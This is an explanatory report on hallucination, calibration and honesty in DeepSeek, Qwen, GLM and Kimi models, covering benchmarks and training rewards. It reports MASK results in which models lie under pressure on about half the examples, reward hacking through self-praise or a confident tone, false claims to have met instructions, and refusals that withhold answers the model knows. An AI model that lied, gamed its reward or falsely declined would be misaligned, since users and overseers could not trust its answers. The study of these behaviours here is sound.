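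*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese for both kinds of hallucination. GPT-5 took the first two places. These are the scores for one model from each of the four developers, where higher is better.

| Model | Avoiding factual errors | Keeping to the text or instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 47 | 80 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 35 | 80 |
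| Qwen 3 | 51 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 |

DeepSeek-R1 has the highest factual score of the four and the lowest faithfulness score, which fits Vectara's account of a knowledgeable model that adds too much. But the faithfulness test may be small. Its scores are all multiples of four, as they would be if it had 25 items worth four points each. If so, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi differ by only three items, which could easily be due to chance.

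HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* concludes that reasoning models avoid hallucinations better than general-purpose models do. Vectara found the opposite for R1 and V3. The school's conclusion calls for the same caution, because it covers both kinds of error together. On faithfulness alone, some of the school's results were worse with thinking. xAI's Grok 3, for example, scored 84 without thinking and 76 with it. Thinking may help a model recall a fact but also give it more material to add to a summary.

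### Pictures and search results

The supplied source can also be a picture. Alibaba and Zhipu have reported their vision models' results on HallusionBench, which awesome.facts.dev's *hallucination-leaderboard* describes as a test of reasoning about images in context. It asks yes-or-no questions about images, some of which the designers have edited so that the right answer changes. For example, a chart of national populations might be edited to make Canada's bar taller than India's. A model that relies on memory will wrongly answer India when asked which country has more people according to the chart. Moonshot's WorldVQA requires the model to supply a name that the picture doesn't contain, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

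With web search, the source is the set of pages the model finds, and the answer usually cites them. A checker has to establish whether any of the pages supports a sentence and whether the cited page is the one that does. A judge that looks only for support somewhere in the set will pass a sentence that cites the wrong page. FRAMES, another benchmark in Moonshot's table, checks even less, because it marks only the final answers to questions that require facts from several pages. DeepSeek-V3 beat K2 on it by 79.2 to 77.1, despite trailing K2 by at least nine points on all three faithfulness tests. A right answer with a false citation earns full marks on such a test, so a developer that wants to show its search answers are honest has to count false citations separately.

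## Admitting ignorance and stating confidence

A model can warn its user about a possible error by declining to answer or by stating its confidence. The developers' reports contain some evidence on how often their models decline, but little on whether the models' stated confidence is reliable. A model that declines questions it might get wrong can still greatly overstate its confidence in the answers it gives.

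### Measuring confidence

Suppose a model gets 500 questions. It declines 300 and answers 200, and it attaches a confidence to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 20 points |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In this example, it is (100 × 15 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 20) / 200, or 11.5 points. A calibration curve plots the share of right answers against the stated confidence, and a perfectly calibrated model's curve is a straight diagonal line.

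The calculation excludes the 300 declined questions. Although the model looks modest because it abstains on 60% of the questions, one in five of its "95% sure" answers is wrong. Poor calibration also leads it to abstain on the wrong questions. A guess with a 50% chance of being right breaks even under the net score, so the model has no reason to withhold its 40 least certain answers. But 28 of them are wrong and 12 are right, which lowers its score by 16 points.

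A model can also have zero calibration error when its confidence is useless. If it gets 67% of its answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 67%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell the good answers from the bad. The Brier score accounts for this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The overconfident model in the table scores 0.204, slightly better than the 0.221 of the model that always gives 67%, because its confidence carries some information about which answers are right.

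### What the developers publish about confidence

The main results tables for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, like the launch table for Kimi K3, have no measure of this kind. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with its rivals on 21 results, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model with its rivals on 23. All of these score the model's answers or how well it follows instructions.

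DeepSeek collected data that could have been used to test whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. It drew up to 64 responses to each question and averaged their accuracy. If 60 of 64 responses agree, the model is in one sense more confident than if they split among eight answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, an early version called R1-Zero averaged 71.0%, but taking the most common of its 64 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%, so agreement was a useful sign of correctness. However, a user who receives a single response can't see this agreement, and the result doesn't show whether the model would express uncertainty.

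Of the four developers, Moonshot came closest to testing stated confidence, with its finding that models were overconfident on WorldVQA.

Two details of Qwen3's training also bear on how the model expresses doubt. Before teaching it to reason, Alibaba removed example responses that clearly showed guesswork without adequate reasoning. This may teach the model to guess less, or to guess without showing it, and only a calibration test would distinguish the two. Users can also limit how long Qwen3 thinks. When it reaches the limit, the software inserts a sentence in the model's own voice that includes the words "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now", which leaves little room for replying that the time was too short. Alibaba published curves showing that accuracy rises with the thinking allowed. A matching curve for confidence would show whether the model is less sure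 of itself when it is cut off early.

### DeepSeek-R1's lower score in Chinese

R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 scores higher on SimpleQA and lower on Chinese SimpleQA. Guo and colleagues also tested R1 before its last round of reinforcement learning, so the table shows when most of the drop on Chinese SimpleQA occurred.

| Model | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.9 | 68.0 |
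| R1 before the last round | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| R1 as released | 30.1 | 63.7 |

The last round raised the English score by 5.2 points and lowered the Chinese score by 3.2. On a test of about 3,000 questions, a 3.2-point drop is roughly 96 questions, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. A general loss of knowledge probably didn't cause the drop, since the English score rose.

In the first version of their paper, from January 2025, Guo and colleagues attributed R1's lower score mainly to refusals. They wrote that safety training had made R1 tend to refuse certain questions, and that without it R1 could have scored above 70%, higher than both V3 and R1's own score before the last round. If the refused questions were on sensitive subjects, a quiz about China would probably contain more of them than an English one, which would explain why the English score didn't suffer. The later version's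 discussion of the main results doesn't attribute the lower score to refusals, and the results tables don't separate refusals from mistakes.

Another of DeepSeek's own tests gives some reason for doubt. On 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics, R1 refused fewer than V3 (5.6% against 8.1%) without the separate filter that screens conversations on DeepSeek's service. But those questions were about dangerous or immoral conduct, and a model can answer most of them and still avoid certain facts. Anyone with R1's weights could find out by running Chinese SimpleQA and counting the answers graded as "not attempted".

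If refusals do explain the drop, they would be a poor sign of honesty. A model that says "I don't know the date" is making a claim about its own knowledge, while a model that says "I can't discuss this" may know the date. Both replies count as abstentions, so a high abstention figure for any model may include both admissions of ignorance and refusals based on policy.

### Alibaba's test of false premises

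A question can also lack a true answer because it assumes something false. Marie Curie accepted both of her Nobel Prizes, so a model asked why she turned down the second should say that she didn't. If it invents a reason instead, it hallucinates and confirms the user's mistake.

Alibaba built CounterFactQA to test whether a model recognizes that a question isn't factual and avoids making up an answer. Higher scores are better. Yang and colleagues used it to track Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, through the later stages of training.

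| Stage just completed | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 50.4 | – |
| Combining the thinking and non-thinking modes | 61.3 | 64.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 68.1 | 66.4 |

With thinking, the score rose by 17.7 points, which would be more than chance even on a test of only 100 questions. This is one of the few places where a developer shows how honesty changed during training, not just the final score. The largest gain, 10.9 points, came when Alibaba taught the model to work both with and without thinking, a step it didn't design to improve honesty. The reasoning stage before it used 3,995 problems with checkable answers, which may have taught the model to look for a solution to every question, and the more varied examples that followed may have weakened that habit. Yang and colleagues give no score from before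 the reasoning stage, so the table can't show whether that stage made the model less honest.

If the score is the percentage of questions handled properly, the finished model still went wrong on nearly a third of them. It is hard to say whether that is good or bad, because CounterFactQA is an in-house test and Yang and colleagues don't give its size, sample questions or scores for rival models. Outsiders can't check the marking for errors or find out whether the training examples resembled the test questions. The description also doesn't mention ordinary questions as a control, and without them a model that objected to every question would score 100.

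Since Alibaba released the weights, outsiders can test the finished model on their own false-premise questions. That would check the model's behaviour but wouldn't verify the 68.1.

### AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a recall test that counts abstentions for models from many developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, and the firm revised it in October 2026. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. The main score is the net score, which ranges from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is again the share of missed questions that a model answers wrongly. A partial answer counts as neither right nor wrong.

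At the launch in 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. These rates imply that Grok 4 gave about as many wrong answers as right ones, while GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers than right ones per hundred questions. Jackson and colleagues describe models with low hallucination rates as having strong "calibration". This is a looser use of the word than the one above, because the test measures only whether models decline to answer, not how confident they say they are.

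According to The Decoder, 10% of the questions are public and the rest are private to keep them out of training data. The public questions make the test easier to check than CounterFactQA. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) compared 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991 between their net scores on the public and private questions, where 1 would be perfect. A developer or customer can therefore run the public questions and expect a similar result, at least until models begin to train on them.

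None of the four Chinese developers was in the top three on any measure in the ranking of November 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate was near 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which, with its net score, implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and less than 5% wrongly. Its accuracy was lower than Fable 5.1's either because it had less knowledge or because it more often withheld answers it could have given correctly.

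The four developers started far behind on this measure. Their 2024 results on Chinese SimpleQA convert to hallucination rates of 75% for Qwen-Max, 82% for GLM-4-Plus, 87% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and 89% for moonshot-v1-8k, compared with 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those figures come from a different test and old models, so they are weak evidence of how the current flagships perform.

### Kimi K3's higher hallucination rate

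Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of about 65% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 39% for K2.6 and 51% for K3. The Decoder took the rise from K2.6 to K3 to mean that K3 fabricates more answers even as it gets more right. All these figures are from the original version of the test, which was easier than the current one. The shares of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate.

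| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 33% | 46% |
| Wrong | 26.1% | 27.5% |
| Declined or partial | 40.9% | 26.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 39% | 51% |
| Right when attempting | 56% | 63% |
| Published net score | +6 | +18 |

Per hundred questions, K3 gave between one and two more wrong answers than K2.6 and 13 more right ones, so an answer from K3 was more likely to be true. Its hallucination rate was 12 points higher mainly because the rate's denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly, shrank. If K3 had only learned the answers to 13 of the questions that K2.6 declined and behaved identically on the rest, it would still have given 26.1 wrong answers, but out of 54 missed questions instead of 67. Its hallucination rate would have been 48%, leaving only three points of the rise to be explained by something else.

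The higher rate still matters because when K3 doesn't know an answer, it gives a false one about half the time, compared with about two times in five for K2.6. There are fewer questions K3 can't answer, but it is more likely to mislead the people who ask them. To improve on both counts, a developer would have to teach the model to decline some of the questions that K2.6 was already getting wrong. The published figures contain no evidence that Moonshot did this with K3.

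### When abstaining is honest

One argument for more abstention is that a wrong date stated confidently looks like a right one, so the user has no reason to check it. If the model says it doesn't know, the user knows to look elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may also suit work with tools, because it can pass a question to a search engine when it doesn't know the answer. Developers can work on lowering the hallucination rate without building a larger model. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rises strongly with model size but the hallucination rate doesn't fall.

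A developer can achieve a low hallucination rate by making its model refuse questions it could have answered. In June 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Small models usually know little, so it probably got that rate by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer, and perhaps many that it could.

K3's hallucination rate could fall without the model getting any better at telling knowledge from guesswork. If Moonshot made K3 decline a random fifth of the questions it now attempts, the model would get 36.8% of all questions right and 22% wrong, and its hallucination rate would fall from 51% to 35%. Its answers would still be right 63% of the time, and users would lose nine correct answers per hundred questions.

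This trick would lower the net score from about 18 to 15, but it lowers the score only for models that start above zero. A model with more wrong answers than right ones raises its net score by refusing at random, up to a maximum of zero if it refuses every question. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have ranked fourth among the leading models when AA-Omniscience launched.

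Excessive refusal is also a problem of honesty. If a model answers "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Mongolia, then names Ulaanbaatar when told to guess, its first reply was misleading. A single correct guess may be luck, so a tester could go back to every question the model declined, require an answer, and count how many it gets right. Few correct answers would indicate real ignorance, while a majority would indicate that the model was withholding things it knew and that its "I don't know" deserves no more trust than a confident guess. Moonshot's forced-answer test of K3 is half of this experiment, which also needs a run on the same pictures in which K3 is free to decline.

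How cautious a model should be also depends on who is asking. Someone settling a bet may welcome an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but a pharmacist checking a dose needs to be much more certain, so no single rule for abstaining suits them both. If a model gives its best answer and adds that it is about 60% sure, each of them can decide whether to rely on it, provided that such answers are right about 60% of the time. Calibration is therefore a more useful skill than abstaining, and it is the one the four developers have published least about. Moonshot even penalized hedging when it trained Kimi K2, which discouraged the model from stating its confidence.

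## How truthfulness enters the training reward

Moonshot applies its penalty on hedging during reinforcement learning, the last part of training. A model becomes more truthful at this stage only if true answers tend to score higher than false ones. All four developers have described how they score answers. Moonshot gives especially detailed information for Kimi K2 and admits that the scoring may have made the model sound overconfident.

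### How an answer gets its score

The model answers the same request several times, and a scoring system gives each answer a reward. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. Moonshot used a method of this kind for K2, and so did DeepSeek for V4.

Because of this comparison, a reward can correct an error only if some of the model's answers avoid it, either by getting the fact right or by expressing doubt. If every answer claims that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, even a perfect judge will give them all the same low score. No answer beats the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

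For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's result with the known answer. Essays and advice have no single correct answer, so developers have usually relied on human preferences. People read two answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score any answer with a single number, so engineers call it a "scalar" reward model. The larger the gap between two answers' scores, the more often people should prefer the higher-scoring one.

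Truth affects these numbers only if the labellers notice errors. Suppose one answer is polished but contains a false date, and the other is plain but correct. The labellers catch the error 30% of the time and then choose the plain answer. When they miss it, they choose the polished answer 80% of the time. The polished answer therefore wins 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it higher.

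Developers can instead list their criteria in a rubric and have a language model judge responses against it. A generative reward model is a judge of this kind that writes its assessment as text. A rubric can include factual accuracy, but the judge must still be able to distinguish true statements from false ones.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026), an experiment on hallucination in long answers, deals with this by putting evidence in the rubric. Each question has its own rubric, which lists key points. Each point has a description, a mark showing whether the answer must include it and, where a reference text is available, supporting evidence. A rubric for a question about Marie Curie might require her two Nobel Prizes and quote a page that names them. The judge could then mark the answer correctly even if it could not recall the second prize. But it could easily miss an invented story about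 her childhood if none of the key points covered it.

### Alibaba's criteria and reference answers

Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5, published in December 2024, lists six criteria for labelling the reward model's training data: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and avoidance of bias. To meet the truthfulness criterion, a response should be factually accurate and faithful to the supplied context. Labellers have to combine all six criteria in one judgment, so they can rank a truthful answer below a less truthful one that is shorter and more helpful.

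The Qwen3 report describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that covers more than 20 kinds of task. Alibaba scored some by fixed rules and some with a reward model based on human preferences. For others, it gave a judge model a reference answer to compare with the response, so the judge didn't have to rely on its own memory. Alibaba also added rewards meant to reduce hallucination when the model answers from retrieved documents.

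Qwen3-32B's score on CounterFactQA, the test of false premises, rose during this stage. But Alibaba changed many things at once, so the increase doesn't show whether these rewards helped.

### GLM-5 and correctness as a prerequisite

*GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) divides the aims of general reinforcement learning into three dimensions. "Foundational correctness" means following instructions and avoiding factual errors, knowledge hallucinations, faulty logic and clumsy language. "Emotional intelligence" covers empathy, insight and a natural style. "Task-specific quality" covers how well the model does particular tasks, such as translation or role-play. Zhipu calls correctness a prerequisite for the other two, because a polished answer with a factual error can still mislead the user.

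The effect of this stated priority depends on how Zhipu combines the scores. Suppose each of the three dimensions gets a score from 0 to 1. A charming but false answer gets 0.2 for correctness and 0.9 for each of the others, while a dull but accurate one gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for each of the others. If Zhipu averages the scores, the false answer wins by 0.67 to 0.63. If an answer must pass on correctness before the other scores count, the accurate answer wins. The word "prerequisite" suggests the second method, but Zhipu's description of the reward system gives no formula or weights.

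The rewards come from three sources:

| Source | Strength, according to Zhipu | Weakness, according to Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Limited to what a rule can express |
| Outcome reward models | Consistent scores and efficient training | The model can exploit superficial patterns |
| Generative reward models | Harder to exploit | Less consistent scores |

A fixed rule can't check most of the facts in a paragraph about the Ming dynasty, so scoring open-ended answers for factual accuracy probably depends mostly on the two kinds of model. Outcome reward models can reward superficial patterns, and the model being trained could learn to produce a confident tone and precise-looking figures without knowing more.

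Zhipu also trained the model to imitate answers written by human experts, because models trained only on model-written text tend to become wordy and formulaic. Zhipu describes these answers as anchors for style and quality. They could also teach the model how a careful expert expresses doubt, if the experts expressed any.

Before this general stage, GLM-5 went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and code, where the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Zhipu chose problems that the previous model, GLM-4.7, solved rarely or never. Like plain accuracy, such a reward presumably gives no credit for admitting failure and so favours guessing. The model therefore practises always answering before the general stage trains it to avoid factual errors. Rewarding correct answers is a reasonable way to train a model to solve problems, and none of the developers could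 easily do without it, but the general rewards may have to undo a habit of guessing.

After the general stage, Zhipu used distillation, in which a model learns to imitate other models, to restore skills that the later stages had weakened. The teachers included the models from the end of the reasoning and general stages. Only one of these two had been trained with the correctness reward, so GLM-5's final behavior came partly from a model trained without it.

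### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

DeepSeek's V4 report describes a bigger change: DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models. For tasks that a program can't check, it prepared training data with rubrics and used the model being trained as a generative reward model to score the answers. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to this scoring, so that the model would improve at writing and assessing answers together. DeepSeek says this gives very robust scores and needs few human annotations.

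V4 is likely to miss factual errors in its own answers because it writes and judges them with the same knowledge. If it wrongly states that a bridge opened in 1931, it will probably accept that date when it marks the answer. A V4-Pro judge would lack the answer to about 42% of questions as hard as those in SimpleQA Verified, unless the rubric supplied it or the judge could search for it.

Self-judging can still catch some errors. V4-Pro recalls more facts when it thinks at length, so a judge that thinks at length could correct some answers the model wrote quickly. A model may also give different dates for the same event in different answers, and a judge can detect from the conflict that at least some of them are wrong. The method is therefore likely to work better on slips and guesses than on false beliefs the model holds consistently.

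The rubrics determine how much truthfulness counts toward the reward. In the passage on these methods, DeepSeek prints the instruction that switches on maximum thinking and the format in which the model calls tools, but no rubric. Outsiders can't tell from it whether a false statement lowers an answer's score more than a clumsy one, or whether "I don't know" earns any credit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) discusses K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and V4 together and describes such practices as "often only partially documented". DeepSeek has been more open about a narrower case, explaining how it rewarded DeepSeekMath-V2 for assessing its own proofs honestly.

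DeepSeek applied these rewards to specialist models, then merged more than ten of them into the final V4 by distillation. This replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used for V3.2. The final model wrote text and learned to match the specialists' word probabilities on it. No judge scored answers for truth during this step, so V4 could only pick up whatever truthfulness the specialists had learned. DeepSeek weights each specialist, typically by importance, but doesn't list the weights alongside the formula.

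### Kimi K2's self-critique

Moonshot also had its model judge its own answers and published part of the rubric. *Kimi K2* lists factuality among the goals of this "self-critique" reward, along with helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning and safety.

Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained K2 on collections of human preferences so that it could act as a competent critic. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several answers to each request, then acted as the critic and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. It used three sets of rubrics: core rubrics for the assistant's basic values, prescriptive rubrics to stop the model from exploiting the reward, and rubrics that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of request. Moonshot made some rubrics mandatory and let the critic weigh the rest against its own judgment, so knowing every rubric would not be enough to work out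 exactly how K2 scored an answer.

A critic that learns only from its own judgments can drift, so Moonshot kept updating it with answers to tasks that have a checkable result. If the critic tended to prefer elegant but wrong solutions to mathematics problems, for example, training on the known results would correct that tendency. Moonshot expected the better judgment to carry over to tasks without a checkable result. This is plausible for errors of reasoning, since an essay can contradict itself just as a proof can. The training is less likely to help with isolated facts, such as when a railway station opened, because a critic can't learn them from mathematics problems.

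Moonshot printed the three core rubrics in an appendix. "Clarity and Relevance" favours short answers that address the user's request, and a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice. "Conversational Fluency and Engagement" favours natural dialogue and a suitable tone. "Objective and Grounded Interaction" concerns manner rather than facts, despite its name, and favours answers that avoid flattery and comments on the conversation itself.

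The two prescriptive rules forbid opening compliments and any sentence that explains why the answer is good. The second rule removes an easy way to cheat, since a model that judges its own work might give a higher score to an answer that contains self-praise.

None of these printed criteria covers whether the answer is true. The data team's rubrics may cover it, and the critic may penalize falsehoods anyway because of its earlier training. But in the published text, factuality appears as a goal of the system, not as a scoring criterion.

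### The penalty on hedging

After presenting the rubrics, Moonshot briefly discusses their limitations. The prescriptive rules prohibit self-assessments, disclaimers and hedging, such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot says the preference for direct, decisive answers may also discourage caution on complex questions, so K2 "may occasionally overstate certainty". It gives no measurement of how often this occurs.

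The admission doesn't quite match the rules printed above it, because neither of the two prescriptive rules mentions hedging. Moonshot may have shortened the list for publication, or the critic may have applied the ban on self-justification to every comment about the answer's quality. Either way, Moonshot says that hedging phrases were often penalized, which matters more for K2's behaviour than the rule's exact wording.

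For example, suppose a user asks when a small town's railway station opened. The model's best guess is 1887, which has a 60% chance of being right. Assume generously that the judge has the correct date. It gives one point for a correct date and nothing for a wrong date or no date, and takes off 0.2 points for hedging.

| Reply | Score if 1887 is right | Score if 1887 is wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
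| "It opened in 1887." | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| "Probably 1887, but I'm not certain." | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.40 |
| "I don't know." | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The plain reply would score 0.2 points higher than the hedged one at any level of confidence, because both give the same date and are right equally often. If the model had only a 10% chance of being right, the plain reply would still average 0.10, compared with −0.10 for the hedged one and zero for "I don't know". Training would therefore teach the model to drop the warning even when the answer is probably wrong and the user most needs the warning.

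If the judge can't determine the correct date, it can only score the replies on style, and the confident reply scores highest whether it is true or false. This is the more realistic case when a model judges its own answers, because a model that is uncertain about a fact when writing is also uncertain about it when judging.

A developer could reward the model for stating the right amount of confidence. One such reward is one minus the Brier score, which is the squared error of the stated confidence. If a plain "1887" counts as 100% confidence, it earns 0.60 on average in the example, while a reply that gives 1887 with 60% confidence earns 0.76. The 0.2-point hedging penalty would outweigh this 0.16-point advantage. A model with a chance *p* of being right gains (1 − *p*)² by stating that chance instead of answering plainly. With the penalty, it would gain from admitting doubt only when it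 was less than about 55% sure.

There is a reasonable case for Moonshot's rule. Many assistants attach "this may not be accurate" to nearly everything, which doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt. Moonshot says that judges often penalize such phrases as uninformative or performative, and a rule against them probably makes K2 more pleasant to use. But the rule penalizes a warning about a date the model is unsure of as much as a warning about the boiling point of water. A better rule would penalize only the hedges that don't match how often the model is right. Moonshot acknowledged this when it wrote that later versions might handle calibrated uncertainty more finely.

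### The sentence-level check

Another reward for truthfulness in K2's training came from the judge that looks for factual sentences the supplied text doesn't support. Moonshot listed this reward with the checkable tasks, alongside mathematics and coding, rather than with the self-critique. Moonshot wanted K2 to stay faithful when it used tools over many steps or built on its own earlier reasoning, where one invented detail can make everything after it wrong. For instruction-following tasks, Moonshot added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have met the user's requirements.

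The faithfulness judge avoids the main weakness of the self-critique because it can check K2's claims against the text it is given. "I'm not certain" makes no factual claim about the world, so it also gives the judge nothing to penalize. K2 therefore lost points for adding a clause that wasn't in the contract it was summarizing, but the self-critique could also lower its score for admitting doubt about a fact from memory.

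Moonshot AI may have changed the hedging rule for later Kimi models. The abstract of its K3 report mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, but doesn't describe the rewards. According to *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, a third party's summary of the report, Moonshot trained nine specialist models, divided by subject and effort, and merged them by distillation. DeepSeek used a similar procedure for V4. Neither the abstract nor the summary shows whether Moonshot kept the hedging rule.

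K2.6's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was about 26 points lower than K2.5's. Such a large drop suggests that Moonshot changed something that affects how readily the model guesses, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a new reward, different training examples or something else.

### Testing whether the rewards work

To find out whether a reward reduces hallucination, a developer has to train the same model twice on the same requests and change only the reward. In *From Refuse to Richness*, all versions within each model family share the same requests, training settings and tests, and differ only in the reward calculation.

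Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek give no such comparison where they describe their general rewards. Zhipu does report that GLM-5 scored eight points higher than GLM-4.7 on Artificial Analysis's general index, partly because of improvements in "knowledge/hallucination". But GLM-5 has twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5 and was trained on more text, and either difference could have improved its knowledge without the correctness reward.

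K2's base model answered 35.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and the finished assistant answered 31.0% correctly after further training, although the base model was shown five examples first. As with V4, the drop could mean lost knowledge or more abstention, but the hedging penalty makes abstention a somewhat less likely explanation for K2.

Developers can test a single rule on small models, which avoids the great expense of training a trillion-parameter model twice. To check whether its new optimizer harmed the model, Moonshot trained two small 3-billion-parameter versions, one with the new technique and one without. It could test the hedging rule in a similar way, by counting how often each version gives a wrong answer without a warning.

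Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B, one of Alibaba's smaller open models, with a binary factuality reward. Each answer received one point if a check against retrieved documents found no error, and zero otherwise. The hallucination rate in short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, partly because the model learned to say "I don't know", which passes the check because it contains no false statement.

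The all-or-nothing score also discourages padding. If each statement in an answer has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with two statements passes 81% of the time and one with ten passes 35% of the time. A score for the share of correct statements would average 90% for both. But an answer that makes no statements always passes, so a developer needs another way to keep the model useful. The required points in the rubrics of *From Refuse to Richness* could do this, because an answer that omits them is incomplete.

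Chen and colleagues also tried a reward from a general judge of answer quality, and it raised the hallucination rate in long answers. This is probably because such judges give higher scores to detailed answers, and a model that adds details beyond its knowledge will get some of them wrong. Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the four developers' flagships and has much less factual knowledge, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them. The result still suggests a risk for any developer that relies on a general judge to improve factual accuracy. Moonshot's faithfulness judge is closer to the binary reward, since it checks for one kind of error and doesn't score style.

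## Lying, and false reports of the model's own work

A factuality reward can reduce the number of false statements a model makes, but it treats mistakes and lies alike. An assertion is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes, so a researcher counting lies first has to find out what the model believes.

### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to 1,500 examples. Each concerns a question with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

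A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to lie without ordering it to. For example, it might ask for a press statement on behalf of an official who has promised that poverty is almost gone. The tester also asks about the same claim neutrally, three times, and adds two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A judge model identifies the answer each reply states or implies, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the belief.

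| Belief when asked neutrally | Assertion under pressure | Accurate belief? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | No |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes |
| Answers disagree | Below 5% | No belief | No |

In the fourth row, the model's statement is true but still counts as a lie because it contradicts what the model believes. Giving an evasive reply or leaving out a relevant fact doesn't count as lying.

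Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the test's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. The test seems to measure what it is meant to, but a difference of two or three points between models means little.

Some of the prompts test something other than lying to the user. One type asks for disinformation, which may deceive later readers but not the user who requests it. In another type, by contrast, the operator privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user something different, which is a lie in the ordinary sense. Averaged over all the models, no type accounts for a disproportionate share of the lies, so dropping the types that don't test lying to the user probably wouldn't change the overall results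 much.

### MASK results for DeepSeek and Qwen

Ren and colleagues tested models from early 2025 and before, including several from DeepSeek and Alibaba but none from Zhipu or Moonshot. All figures in the table are percentages of examples.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 25.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.2 | 49.2 | 27.6 | 66.0 |
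| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.7 | 42.9 | 32.4 | 79.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.9 | 15.4 | 68.7 | 20.8 |

DeepSeek-V3 and the large Qwen model lied on about half the examples, somewhat more often than GPT-4o and nearly twice as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1 lied less than V3, though both have the same base model, so R1's further training or its reasoning before answering may have reduced its lying. Over ten attempts at each prompt, V3 lied at least once on 67.4% of the examples and Claude on 42.1%.

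The bottom row shows that the usual MASK score, the share of examples without a lie, favors models that rarely commit themselves, as the hallucination rate does. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, scores 84.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 73.4, but the tiny model seldom had a consistent belief to contradict. On the examples where each model was clearly either honest or lying, Qwen2.5-0.5B lied 49% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude and 72% for DeepSeek-V3.

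Across 27 models on this test, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). A rising SimpleQA score is therefore not evidence that a developer's model lies less.

### The Anzen audit of Kimi K3

More recent results come from a small firm, Anzen Research. In August, Agarwal (2026, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*) ran 1,000 MASK examples on Kimi K3 and three comparison models. (He is not the Agarwal who co-wrote MASK.) Higher scores are better.

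| Model and set-up | MASK score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, reasoning on, filter active | 0.94 |
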